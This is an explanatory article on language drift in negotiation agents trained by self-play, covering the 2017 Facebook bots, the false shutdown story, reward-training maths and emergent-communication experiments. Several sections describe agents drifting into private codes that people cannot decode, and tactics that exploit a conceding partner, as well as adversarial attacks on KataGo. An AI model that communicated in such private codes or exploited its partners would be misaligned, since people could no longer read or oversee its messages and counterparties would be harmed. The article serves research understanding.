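# Language drift when negotiation agents train by self-play

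## How a machine learns to bargain against itself

A negotiation agent is a computer program that bargains with a person or another program, usually by exchanging messages in ordinary language. Developers can train it on records of human bargaining or let it practise, often through self-play, in which it learns from games against copies of itself. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go, and a computer can generate an unlimited number of practice games. Bargaining is harder because the moves are sentences and the agent will eventually face people who took no part in its training. Two copies that practise only on each other may score very well while using language that people cannot follow or tactics that people will not tolerate. The best-known example is a set of bots that Facebook's AI researchers trained in 2017, using a game that later researchers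 have continued to use.

### Deal or No Deal

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had two players divide a pool of five to seven objects (books, hats and balls). Both players see the pool, but each sees only their own list of what the objects are worth to them. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, but they value the objects differently. Every kind of object is worth something to at least one player, and at least one kind is worth something to both, so they can never both score 10.

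The players take turns writing free text, which they can use to make offers, ask questions, bluff or chat. When one of them marks the negotiation as finished, each separately states who gets what. If the two statements match, each player scores the value of the objects it receives; if they conflict, both score zero. After ten turns the players may also give up, in which case both score zero. The messages affect the score only through their effect on the two final statements.

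Players A and B are dividing one book, two hats and three balls. A values the book at 1, each hat at 3 and each ball at 1. B values the book at 4, the hats at nothing and each ball at 2. If A takes the book and the hats and B takes the balls, A scores 1 + 6 = 7 and B scores 6. If A then trades the book for one ball, A still scores 6 + 1 = 7, but B now has the book and two balls and scores 4 + 4 = 8, two points more than before.

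A deal is Pareto-optimal if nobody can improve it for one side without making it worse for the other. The hats-and-book deal fails that test. Since B has no use for hats, any deal that passes must give both hats to A, which leaves eight candidates:

| A takes both hats and | A scores | B scores | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 6 | 10 | yes |
| one ball | 7 | 8 | yes |
| two balls | 8 | 6 | yes |
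| three balls | 9 | 4 | yes |
| the book | 7 | 6 | no |
| the book and one ball | 8 | 4 | no |
| the book and two balls | 9 | 2 | no |
| the book and three balls | 10 | 0 | yes |

Pareto optimality tests for waste, not fairness, so a deal that gives A everything passes. To avoid wasteful deals, the players have to find out that B would much rather have the book than a ball, and they can only do that by talking.

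Researchers judge an agent over many such games, using several measures. The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a valid deal. The average score over all games counts each failed negotiation as zero, while the average score over agreed games leaves failures out. Suppose A and B play the example four times. In two games they agree that A gets the hats and one ball, in another that A gets the hats and the book, and in the last their final statements conflict, so there is no deal. The agreement rate is 75%. A's average score is 7 over agreed games but 5.25 over all games. Two of the three deals, or 67%, are Pareto-optimal. A stubborn agent can raise its score over agreed games while losing so many deals that its score over all games falls, so the score over agreed games is hard to interpret without the agreement rate.

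For comparison, in the 5,808 human dialogues that Lewis and colleagues collected, people reached agreement 80.1% of the time, and 76.9% of their deals were Pareto-optimal. In the other deals, at least one person could have scored more without the other scoring less.

### Imitation and reward

The obvious way to build a bargaining program is to have it copy people. An imitation model is trained only to predict what human negotiators said and agreed to. Given the values and the conversation so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word the human actually wrote. In a negotiation, the program draws its words from these predictions. Facebook described this as guessing what a human would say at each point when it announced the work. This method almost guarantees that the program's language stays close to human language. When two imitation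 models talked to each other, 76% of their messages appeared word for word in the training data.

The imitation model negotiated poorly, though. Against human players, it averaged 6.2 points in games that ended in agreement, while its partners averaged 7.6. Over all games, the averages were 4.7 and 5.8. Lewis and colleagues found it too willing to compromise, and attributed this partly to there being few ways to accept an offer but many ways to word a counter-offer. Suppose 40% of people in some position accept with the same short phrase, while the other 60% make counter-offers in thirty different wordings, each used by 2%. The acceptance phrase is then by far the most probable single message, even though most people would make a counter-offer. The researchers also made the model favour its most probable words more strongly, which presumably made it accept even more often.

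Much newer systems show a similar pattern. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people and language models negotiated in a game of conquest, and the models accepted deals without a counter-offer 67.6% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the people. This parallel is looser because those models had learned from far more than negotiation transcripts and may concede for other reasons.

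Imitation also requires records of human bargaining, which are scarce. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) listed eleven collections. The largest held 6,682 dialogues and the smallest ten, though those ten averaged over 2,300 turns each. Richer conversations cost more to collect. The recruitment notice for *CaSiNo* (2021), a collection in which people haggle over camping supplies, offered each participant two dollars for a completed task of about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to three dollars. The dialogues from Deal or No Deal were far cheaper, at 15 cents each before bonuses, but *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018) objects that most messages in such games are bare offers, with little of the persuasion and fact-finding of real negotiation. A model trained to imitate them therefore has few examples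 of either to learn from.

Learning from reward avoids both problems. After each complete game, the training algorithm uses the agent's score to adjust the probability of the words it used. Lewis and colleagues' version subtracts a running average of earlier scores from the new one. If the average is 5.5 and the agent scores 7, every word it wrote in that game becomes a little more probable in similar positions; if it scores zero, every word becomes less probable. Words near the end of the conversation receive larger adjustments. A firm counter-offer that tends to bring better deals will therefore become more common even if few people would have made it, and so will a garbled one, because the score does not depend on the quality of the English.

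The agent needs an opponent in every game, and paying people to play would bring back the shortage that reward learning was supposed to avoid. So the developer uses a copy of the agent. Both copies may learn, so that the partner changes along with the agent, or the copy may be a frozen partner, whose parameters stay fixed while the agent trains against it. Lewis and colleagues froze the partner in their reported experiments.

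### Why self-play works in Go

The case for self-play rests largely on board games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go by playing itself, with both sides learning and no human knowledge beyond the rules. There is a theoretical reason to expect such success in two-player zero-sum games like Go, where whatever one player gains the other loses. A strategy learned against a copy in such a game can be safe against every opponent.

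The argument relies on the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Suppose that self-play, with both copies learning, settles on an equilibrium in which the first player uses strategy s, the second uses t, and the first player's expected payoff is u(s, t) = v. If a stranger replaces the second player and uses another strategy, t′, the stranger can't do better than t did, because t was already the best reply to s. In a zero-sum game, the first player therefore does no worse, so u(s, t′) ≥ v whatever the stranger does. In a balanced game, this means the first player doesn't lose on average to anybody, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*.

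Self-play may not reach the equilibrium assumed so far. Two copies that keep responding to each other's latest strategy can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, warns of such cycles in games with hidden information, such as poker. Suitable algorithms avoid this problem. *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bai and Jin, 2020) gives one for zero-sum games with finitely many states and actions, which explores systematically and chooses the moves for both sides. The paper proves that the learned strategies' total shortfall against opponents who reply perfectly to them grows only with the square root of the number of steps played (ignoring logarithmic factors), so the average shortfall shrinks towards zero.

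However, their bound also grows with the number of states, and Go has about 10^172. No real program comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions, so even a superhuman one can have serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker. KataGo's developer later added games of this kind to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a retrained attacker still won 56% of its games against an updated KataGo that was searching far more deeply than superhuman play requires.

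Beating KataGo took a deliberate search for weaknesses, but a bargaining agent can fail against an ordinary partner who is not trying to exploit it.

### Why the guarantee lapses in bargaining

The proof for Go relies on the fact that if an unfamiliar opponent does no better, the agent does no worse. This doesn't hold in bargaining, where both can do worse. If a deal is worth 7 points to the agent and 8 to its partner, and the partner walks away, neither gets those points.

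Whether the guarantee applies depends on how the game is scored, not on the items being divided. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) rewarded each player with their own points plus λ times the other player's. With λ = −1, the game is zero-sum. In the example above, A would then earn 7 − 6 = 1 from the hats-and-book deal and 7 − 8 = −1 from the hats-and-one-ball deal, so the swap that helps B hurts A. Under the ordinary rules, λ is 0, so A earns 7 from either deal and the guarantee no longer applies.

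*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) defines an agent's vulnerability as its payoff with its training partners minus its worst payoff with new ones. An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game has a vulnerability of zero. In the paper's simplest counterexample, which is not zero-sum, two players each choose a or b, and each scores 1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ. One run of self-play may settle on a and another on b. Each agent then scores 1 with its training partner but 0 with an agent from the other run, so its vulnerability is 1, the entire payoff.

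The same thing can happen with the books and balls. Two separate training runs on the example, with both copies learning in each, might settle on different deals. In the first, A gets the hats and one ball, so A scores 7 and B scores 8. In the second, A gets the hats and two balls, so A scores 8 and B scores 6. Both deals are Pareto-optimal, and in neither run can a player gain by claiming more, because conflicting claims score zero. But if the A from the second run is paired with the B from the first, each claims two of the three balls. Unless one gives way, both score zero, though each is doing what worked in training.

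These agents lack a shared convention. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that, once known, is enough for them to coordinate, and gives English and French as examples. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) reports that, in a traffic simulation with ten learning agents, different training runs settled on different sides of the road. The agents earned high rewards with the partners they had trained with and lower ones with agents from incompatible runs. They could not have learned from more practice which side the rest of the world drives on. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that an agent that starts from nothing and learns to cooperate over a free-form channel would almost certainly not arrive at English, even with unlimited computing power.

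Conventions can govern moves as well as words. Bakhtin and colleagues describe an earlier agent, DORA, which learned the board game Diplomacy by self-play, without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player zero-sum version, but in the full seven-player game it played poorly with anyone except copies of itself. The extra players complicate the comparison, because the guarantees for self-play in two-player zero-sum games can also fail when there are more players. But this version of Diplomacy allows no messages, so language cannot have caused DORA's poor play.

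A bargaining agent can develop problems in its language or its tactics, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the other. Language drift occurs when training for a reward moves an agent's messages away from the form, meaning or use that human speakers give them. A degenerate tactic is a way of bargaining that scores well against the training partner but fails against other competent partners, and an agent can use one while writing flawless English.

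## The 2017 Facebook negotiation bots

Lewis and colleagues wanted a program that could bargain with people. In one training setup, the bots began writing broken English. In others, their English stayed readable but they bargained badly. Press reports made the broken English famous but got much of the story wrong. The agent whose results the researchers published came from a different setup and wrote ordinary English.

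### Building the imitation model

The 5,808 human dialogues covered 2,236 scenarios, each consisting of a pool of objects and the two players' values. Lewis and colleagues set aside 252 scenarios, with 526 dialogues, to test the model on scenarios it had not been trained on. Each remaining dialogue could supply two training examples, one from each player's side. An example began with six numbers: how many books, hats and balls there were, and what one of each was worth to that player. The conversation followed, with markers showing which player wrote what, and the example ended with the division the player had entered.

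The model was a small recurrent neural network, which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it as a list of numbers. This one summarized the conversation in 128 numbers. It learned all its English from people haggling over books, hats and balls in messages that averaged 7.6 words. It learned to predict both players' words and the final division of the items, so it could later play out a whole negotiation by itself.

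### The reward rule

The researchers then trained this imitation model further with REINFORCE, a standard rule for learning from rewards. After each complete game between the agent, A, and its partner, B, A's parameters, written θ, change by

Δθ = η Σ γ^(T−t) (r − μ) ∇ log p(x_t | x_0 … x_(t−1), g)

The sum covers only A's words. For each word x_t, p is the probability A assigned to it, given the conversation so far and A's goals g (the six numbers). The gradient ∇ log p is the change in the parameters that would make the word more probable, and η sets the step size. r is A's score, μ is the running average of earlier scores, and T is the length of the dialogue. The discount γ, which the researchers set at 0.95, gives more weight to words near the end.

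With an average of 5.5 and a score of 7, as before, the last word of the game gets a weight of 1.5. A word 20 places earlier gets 0.95^20 × 1.5, or about 0.54, and a word 50 places earlier (roughly the length of a whole human dialogue) gets about 0.12. Words that did nothing to win the points also get positive weights, and the formula has no term for good English.

### What happened when both bots learned

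In some early experiments, A and B both learned in this way. Lewis and colleagues report that updating both agents "led to divergence from human language". They do not report how many runs they tried, how quickly the language changed or how far it diverged.

*Deal of No Deal*, Lewis's slides for a talk on the project, includes some of the output. One bot wrote "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops, and the other replied "balls have zero to me to me to me", with many more repetitions. Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), reprinted from The Atlantic, includes a longer transcript of twelve messages. The first bot writes "everything else" five times and mostly varies the number of "i"s before it. The second starts every message with "balls have" and repeats "to me" seven or eight times. The words are English and fit the game, but a person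 would not write these sentences.

The slides list two remedies. The researchers froze B as a fixed copy of the imitation model, so it kept answering much as the people in the data had, and A could no longer develop odd wordings with a partner that was changing in step with it. They also gave A one ordinary imitation update, on 16 human examples, after every four reward updates. Because the probabilities of all possible next words add up to one, raising those of the words people wrote lowers the rest. The researchers used 4,086 simulated conversations, so if each one produced a reward update, A also received about a thousand imitation updates.

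Both remedies are language anchors, parts of training that keep an agent's messages close to human language. Lewis and colleagues do not report a run with only one of them, so their results do not show whether freezing the partner would have been enough, or whether imitation updates alone could have kept two learning agents speaking English.

The published agent trained against a frozen copy of the model it had started from, rather than against another model that was also learning. Lewis and colleagues still call this self-play, and Facebook wrote that the model practised thousands of negotiations "against itself". The garbled messages came from a setup that the researchers had abandoned, and none of their published scores come from it.

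A Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that after some adjustments the bots developed bad strategies, even though people could still follow their conversations. Lewis's slides include a readable exchange in which the bots argue over hats and end without a deal. In the same slides, Lewis describes reward training as sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training starts, such as the size of each update.

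### Planning ahead with dialogue rollouts

Lewis and colleagues also raised the score without further training by using dialogue rollouts, in which the agent simulates the rest of the negotiation before it sends a message. The agent draws ten candidate messages from its own model. For each candidate, it simulates the conversation to the end five times, generating both sides' messages, and calculates its score. It sends the candidate with the highest average, which gives less weight to outcomes to which the model assigns a lower probability.

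In one example in the slides, the opponent offers the agent one book and wants everything else. The agent can accept, or it can refuse and demand all three hats. If it accepts, it gets 2 points in the simulated games. If it refuses, the opponent gives in completely in one simulation, which gets the agent 9 points, and offers two hats in another, which gets it 6. Refusing averages 7.5 points, so the agent refuses. An imitation model without rollouts would often accept.

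Rollouts don't change the model's parameters, so they cannot make its English drift over time. The agent chooses among messages that its model would have produced anyway, though it may choose unusual ones. The accuracy of its forecasts is limited by how well the model predicts an opponent's behavior, which it learned from the same data.

### Scores in the simulation

The researchers tested four agents against the imitation model on the scenarios they had set aside. The scores below are out of 10 and count failed negotiations as zero.

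| Agent | Agent's score | Imitation model's score | Agreement rate | Pareto-optimal deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 5.5 | 87.9% | 49.6% |
| Reward training | 7.1 | 4.2 | 89.9% | 58.6% |
| Imitation with rollouts | 7.3 | 5.1 | 92.9% | 63.7% |
| Reward training with rollouts | 8.3 | 4.2 | 94.4% | 74.8% |

Reward training raised the agent's score by 1.7 points and lowered its opponent's by 1.3, so most of the gain came at the opponent's expense. Rollouts alone raised the agent's score slightly more and lowered the opponent's by only 0.4 points. Combining the two gave the agent its highest score and wasted the least, but the opponent scored no higher than with reward training alone.

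These scores come from new scenarios, but the opponent was the same frozen imitation model that the reward-trained agent had faced throughout training. That model was known to concede too easily. Against people, reward training without rollouts lowered both the agreement rate and the agent's average score over all games.

To see how far the agents' language had moved, the researchers measured perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a text. They took the human messages from the test set and looked at the probability each model gave to every word that a person had actually written. For N words, perplexity is

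exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(x_t))

A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. The imitation model scored 5.47 and the reward-trained agent 5.86, so the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct word fell slightly, from about 18.3% to 17.1%. This drop applies only to the agent with both language anchors. The researchers published no perplexity for the runs in which both bots learned.

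Lewis and colleagues caution that higher perplexity may reflect different decisions about what to say as well as worse language. Suppose people accept an offer 40% of the time and the imitation model predicts that rate. A tougher agent that accepts only 10% of the time will predict people's acceptances badly, so its perplexity can rise even if it writes perfect English.

Their other measure supports the caution. The researchers had each agent rank 2,083 different human messages by how well they fitted a point in a conversation, and recorded the rank of the message the person had actually sent. Its average rank was 521.8 with the imitation model and very slightly better, at 517.6, with the reward-trained agent. When the imitation model used rollouts, the average worsened to 844.1, although the model's parameters had not changed. Rollouts select messages for their expected score, so they would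 naturally move far from typical human choices, and this shift reveals little about grammar.

### How the shutdown story spread

Facebook announced the work on 14 June 2017. Its blog post explained that the researchers had frozen one model because, when both agents learned, they had "developed their own language for negotiating". That phrase does not appear in the paper.

The phrase about non-human language was easy to miss. Axios' *Facebook unveils a chatbot that can bluff and negotiate* focused on the bluffing and described bots "speaking grammatical English". The Atlantic did notice the phrase, and by 16 June Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) was quoting its report of "a buried line". The Next Web published *Facebook's AI accidentally created its own language* (2017) on 19 June, and also called the language "mostly gibberish". On 20 June, The Atlantic published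 its transcript of the bots' conversation and explained that the researchers had adjusted their model to keep the conversation readable.

Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook "shutting" its AI* (2017), a fact-check first published by the Indian site BOOM, traces how the story spread. On 14 July, Co.Design, part of Fast Company, printed a short exchange between "Bob" and "Alice" and reported that Facebook had chosen to make its bots use plain English. On 29 July, the website Inquisitr reused the exchange in a story that recalled Skynet, the hostile computer network in the Terminator films. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr the next day, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and many Indian outlets took the story from IANS.

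By then, news outlets were presenting the researchers' adjustment as an emergency. Firstpost's *Facebook researchers shut down AI bots that started speaking in a language* (2017), citing Tech Times, reported that Facebook "had to pull the plug". Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* said the company acted because "things got out of hand". In Britain, the Mirror, Sun, Independent and Telegraph all ran alarming versions of the story on 1 August, as The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) reported the next day. An Australian television channel called the incident an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017).

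The dates rule out the emergency described in these accounts. IANS placed the shutdown a few days after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg argued publicly, on 24 and 25 July, about the dangers of AI. About six weeks before that argument, on 14 June, Facebook had described the frozen partner and the training on human language as part of a finished experiment.

The researchers' own statements fit this order of events. Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still running. The team had stopped some experiments because the bots were not using English words as people do, then used additional techniques to correct this. Dhruv Batra, another researcher, complained on 31 July that reporters had confused changing an experiment's parameters with unplugging an AI. Rash (2017), in *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, quoted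 a Facebook spokesperson who said that a private language "wasn't what they set out to investigate". All three had an interest in calming the story, but the paper and blog post, which predate the alarm, match their accounts.

The word "shutdown" had some basis, since the team had ended some training runs. Lewis pointed out that researchers do this every time they stop a job on a machine.

Some of the corrections introduced new errors. The Register wrote that the researchers had found and fixed a software bug, but Lewis and colleagues describe no bug, and the training rule had worked as written. Rash reported that the bots received points for efficiency, but the score counted only the value of the objects they won. The original rumour also continued to circulate after the corrections, and Misbar was still rebutting it in 2021 in *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic*.

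### Whether the strings meant anything

The claim that the bots invented a language is harder to settle. Lewis told Snopes that "in some sense" they had a simple language that they could use with each other but that people found hard to understand. Batra gave the example that if one agent says "the" five times, the other might take it to mean five copies of an item. Neither published a translation of the actual messages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Facebook Pulls the Plug as Two AIs Invent Their Own Language* quoted Batra as saying that "there aren't bilingual speakers of AI and human languages".

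Other writers translated the messages anyway. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, correctly rejects the shutdown story but interprets "i i can i i i everything else" as asking for three items and giving the partner the rest. He does not explain why only the last three of the five "i"s count. Quartz, also correcting the panic, suggested that "iii" might mean "want" or "orange", but the game had no oranges.

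Checking a translation of the bots' messages would require the pool of objects, both players' values and the final statements from many games. If the number of "i"s stood for a number of objects, it should rise and fall with the number the bot claimed at the end. Changing the number of "i"s in a message should also change what the partner entered. Lewis and colleagues published no such test, and the transcript in The Atlantic does not include the values or the final division.

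The best evidence that the messages carried information is the spokesperson's remark to The Atlantic that conversations like this sometimes still led to deals. Bots guessing at random would rarely agree on a division, because a pool of one book, two hats and three balls can be divided in 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 ways. But two bots that train together could settle on a fixed habit, such as giving all the hats to whichever speaks first. Their final statements would then match even if neither used the other's words. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how often the garbled conversations succeeded and whether the deals reflected what each bot valued.

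Several reports called the strings an efficient shorthand, but the transcript does not support this. The line that begins "Balls have zero" and then repeats "to me" is 20 words long, more than twice the average length of a human message in the data. In Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017), the linguist Mark Liberman found the strings strikingly similar to what Google Translate produced when people gave it certain kinds of nonsense. He was willing to call them a "language" in the loose sense that people use for computer code. He doubted that the bots had anything like a new human language, but thought there was too little information to be sure.

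## What language drift is and why reward permits it

The 2017 transcripts are too short to decode. Researchers have since studied the same process in simpler games, where they know what each message had to convey and can check whether a person would understand it.

### Three kinds of drift

The definition of language drift requires a starting point, a group of human speakers for comparison, and a cause, which is training for a reward. An agent has drifted if it starts from an imitation model and writes worse English than that model after reward training. If the imitation model itself writes poor English because it was trained on too little text, that is not drift.

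*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) divides drift into structural, semantic and pragmatic kinds. Its agents played a game in which a speaker described one of two pictures and a listener had to pick it out. The same division applies to bargaining, for example when agents divide one book, two hats and three balls.

Structural drift damages a message's grammar and fluency, as in the Facebook bots' repeated "to me to me to me."

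Semantic drift changes what words refer to but leaves the sentence intact. Suppose two agents have come to use "book" for the hats and "hats" for the book. One writes "I'll take the book and you can have the hats", and both enter a division that gives the writer the two hats. A person reading that sentence would give the writer the book instead, and the deal would fail. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) reports a real case in a translation task, where one agent wrote "punk" 15 times in the 35 sentences that called for "child".

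In pragmatic drift, a sentence is well formed and true in its ordinary sense, but the agents infer something from it that a person would not. Suppose one agent writes "I'd like both hats, please", and its partner has learned that "please" means the writer also wants one ball. The partner enters two hats and a ball for the writer, while a person would enter only the hats.

Lazaridou and colleagues showed that pragmatic drift can occur on its own. Their speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and accurate, and the listener learned alongside it. When reward could change only how the speaker chose among captions, the trained listener picked the right picture 88% of the time and people 92%. When reward could also change how both agents processed the pictures, the trained listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell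 to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the trained listener got it right. The researchers suggest that the two agents shared a private meaning for the sentence, perhaps a yellow hat or a darker picture. People's accuracy fell by only four points, but checking the captions for grammar or truth could not have revealed why.

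Pragmatic drift is easy to confuse with a degenerate tactic, but only drift makes a person misunderstand the message. An agent that demands the whole pool in plain English because its training partner always gives in is using a degenerate tactic. A person will understand the demand and refuse it.

### Six codes with the same reward

A small signalling game shows why reward training permits all of this. A sender wants a book, a hat or a ball, each with equal probability. It sends one of the words "book", "hat" and "ball", and the receiver hands over one item. Both score 1 if it is the item the sender wanted and 0 otherwise.

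If the sender uses a different word for each item, it has three choices of word for the book, two for the hat and one for the ball, which makes 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 codes. A receiver that knows the code always succeeds, so all six earn the full reward, but only one gives the words their English meanings. With ten items and ten words, there are 3,628,800 such codes.

Write σ(w|i) for the probability that the sender uses word w when it wants item i, and ρ(i|w) for the probability that the receiver hands over i on reading w. The expected reward is

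U = ⅓ Σ_i Σ_w σ(w|i) ρ(i|w)

Swapping two words everywhere, for both players, only reorders the terms in this sum, so U stays the same and contains no information about which code is English. As Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) write in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, agents that optimize only for the task "have no incentive to preserve the initial language structure".

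Equal rewards do not yet explain why a pair that starts in English would leave it. Let x be the probability that the sender swaps "hat" and "ball", and y the probability that the receiver swaps their meanings. When the sender wants a hat or a ball, it gets the right item if neither player swaps or if both do:

P = (1 − x)(1 − y) + xy

Increasing x changes P at the rate 2y − 1, and increasing y changes it at the rate 2x − 1. When both players swap less than half the time, both rates are negative, so the average update moves the pair back towards English. When both swap more than half the time, the average update moves them towards the swapped code. A pair that speaks English well is therefore fairly unlikely to drift, but a pair near the midpoint could end up with either English or the swapped code.

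Training works from individual games, though, which are noisy. If x and y are both 0.1, the two players swap together in 1% of games. When they do, they score 1, and the update makes the swap slightly more likely for both. Plain English succeeds in 81% of games, so it will almost always prevail. At 0.4 each, shared swaps succeed in 16% of games and English in only 36%, so a run of lucky swaps can push both probabilities past the midpoint, especially if each update is large. An imitation model that has seen a word only a few times may start near these values.

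If the partner is frozen with y at 0.1, the rate for x is always −0.8, so on average the sender moves back towards English however often it swaps. The swapped code becomes a second stable outcome only when both copies learn. Freezing the partner does not prevent drift in wording that the partner ignores.

Agents can drift from English more easily when they use a real vocabulary, because it contains spare words. Suppose the receiver has learned to treat "cap" as another word for "hat". The sender earns the same reward with either, so "cap" can replace "hat" completely. "Hat" can then become a second word for the ball, and once it has replaced "ball", "ball" is free to mean the hat. The pair has now swapped the two words without passing through the confusion at the midpoint. The receiver has to learn each new use, but in a conversation it can often guess the meaning from the rest of the sentence.

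Repetition has a slightly different explanation. REINFORCE also adjusts words that did nothing to earn the score, but the increases and decreases for such a word cancel out on average over many games. Training therefore neither favours the word nor removes it, and its frequency varies randomly with the results of the games in which it appeared. If messages barely affect the score, this applies to most of their words. Lee and colleagues found that their agent, which had no explicit reason to end a message, tended to repeat the same word until they limited message length. People stop talking partly because talking takes effort, but the score in Deal or No Deal doesn't penalise longer messages.

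Repetition can also be useful. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) reports that senders in games like this one use all the length available to them because receivers can tell longer messages apart more easily. People, by contrast, use short expressions for the things they mention most. A string of repeated words may therefore help the receiver or mean nothing, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone.

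### Codes invented from nothing

Unlike the Facebook bots, some agents learn to communicate without having seen any human language. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) studied such agents in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*. Their co-author Dhruv Batra had also worked on the negotiation bots.

Their game has 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four styles and four shapes. The answering agent sees an object. The questioning agent can't see it but knows which two attributes it has to find out, such as colour and shape. They exchange symbols with no preset meaning over two rounds, then the questioner guesses both attributes. Both agents receive 1 for a correct guess and −10 for a wrong one, so their interests are identical. The researchers trained both agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest, varying how many symbols each agent had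 and whether the answerer could remember the previous round.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer has memory? | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols each, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of symbols. The agents usually failed on new objects, which had no assigned pair. When the questioner had 3 symbols and the answerer had 12, the questioner used its first symbol to indicate which two attributes it wanted, and the answerer used its two replies together to identify the combination. The same symbol could mean different things in the two rounds. Each symbol acquired a steady meaning only when the answerer had four symbols and no memory, so that a certain reply to the question about colour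 always meant blue. The agents could then describe many objects they had never seen by combining familiar parts, as people do.

The agents scored perfectly on the training objects in all three versions, so they earned the same reward there whether they used the catalogue or the orderly code. Kottur and colleagues got the orderly code by restricting what the agents could send and remember. Even that code was not English, although a person could learn it from a short table.

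These agents started without a human language, so their codes are not drift. Lu and colleagues used one game to compare agents that first learn a language with agents that start from nothing. A sender describes objects that have five properties with five possible values each, 3,125 objects in all, and a fixed language has one correct word for each of the 25 values. The researchers first taught the agents this language imperfectly, so that the sender chose about 65% of its words correctly for unfamiliar objects, and then trained both sender and receiver for reward. The share of correct words rose, but the share of properties that the receiver recovered ended up higher than the share of correct words. The receiver apparently got some properties right from incorrect words. Agents that started from nothing used almost none of the words correctly.

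Reward training can improve an agent's use of some words while corrupting its use of others. An agent that starts with human language may keep most of it, which makes the drift harder to notice than a code invented from scratch.

### When interests conflict

Players in these games want the same thing, but bargainers partly compete, so each has reason to doubt what the other writes. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that do not directly affect payoffs, do not bind the sender and cannot be verified. "I need the book" is cheap talk in Deal or No Deal. If A gave up the book to every partner who wrote this, any partner who valued the book at all would write it, and A would learn almost nothing from it.

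In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much cheap talk can convey between rational players. In their main example, the sender knows a number m, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the receiver picks a number after reading the message. The receiver wants to pick m itself, while the sender wants it to pick m + b. Each loses the square of the distance from its own target, so b measures the conflict between them. The sender can credibly distinguish at most N ranges of m, where N is the largest whole number for which

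2N(N − 1)b < 1

If b is 0.05, N is 3. The sender can reveal only whether m is below about 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47, because it would gain by exaggerating if its messages were more precise. If b is 0.25 or more, N is 1 and the message conveys nothing.

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues looked for the same effect in learning agents. They adapted the Facebook game, replacing books, hats and balls with peppers, cherries and strawberries. Both agents learned, starting with no language. At each turn one agent proposed a division, and its partner could end the game by accepting it. The researchers could show proposals to the partner or hide them, and the partner could accept a proposal even when it was hidden. They could also let the agents exchange strings of arbitrary symbols as cheap talk. They varied the number of turns randomly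 between 4 and 10, because with a fixed limit the first agent could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

In some pairs, which were selfish, each agent earned only its own score. In the others, both agents earned the sum of the two scores. Selfish pairs that could exchange only symbols reached 75% of the highest possible combined score, about the same as the 77% they reached with no communication. When they could also see each other's proposals, they reached 87%. Pairs that earned the summed score reached 99% with symbols alone and 95% with no communication.

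Most messages between selfish agents were a single symbol repeated. To test whether the messages carried information, Cao and colleagues trained a separate program to infer the agents' hidden values from them. It identified the second agent's values correctly 81% of the time for pairs that shared their scores and 25% of the time for selfish pairs, when guessing would give 20%. Even in the sharing pairs, the first agent's messages revealed very little. The second agent reported its values, and the first compared them with its own and proposed the division.

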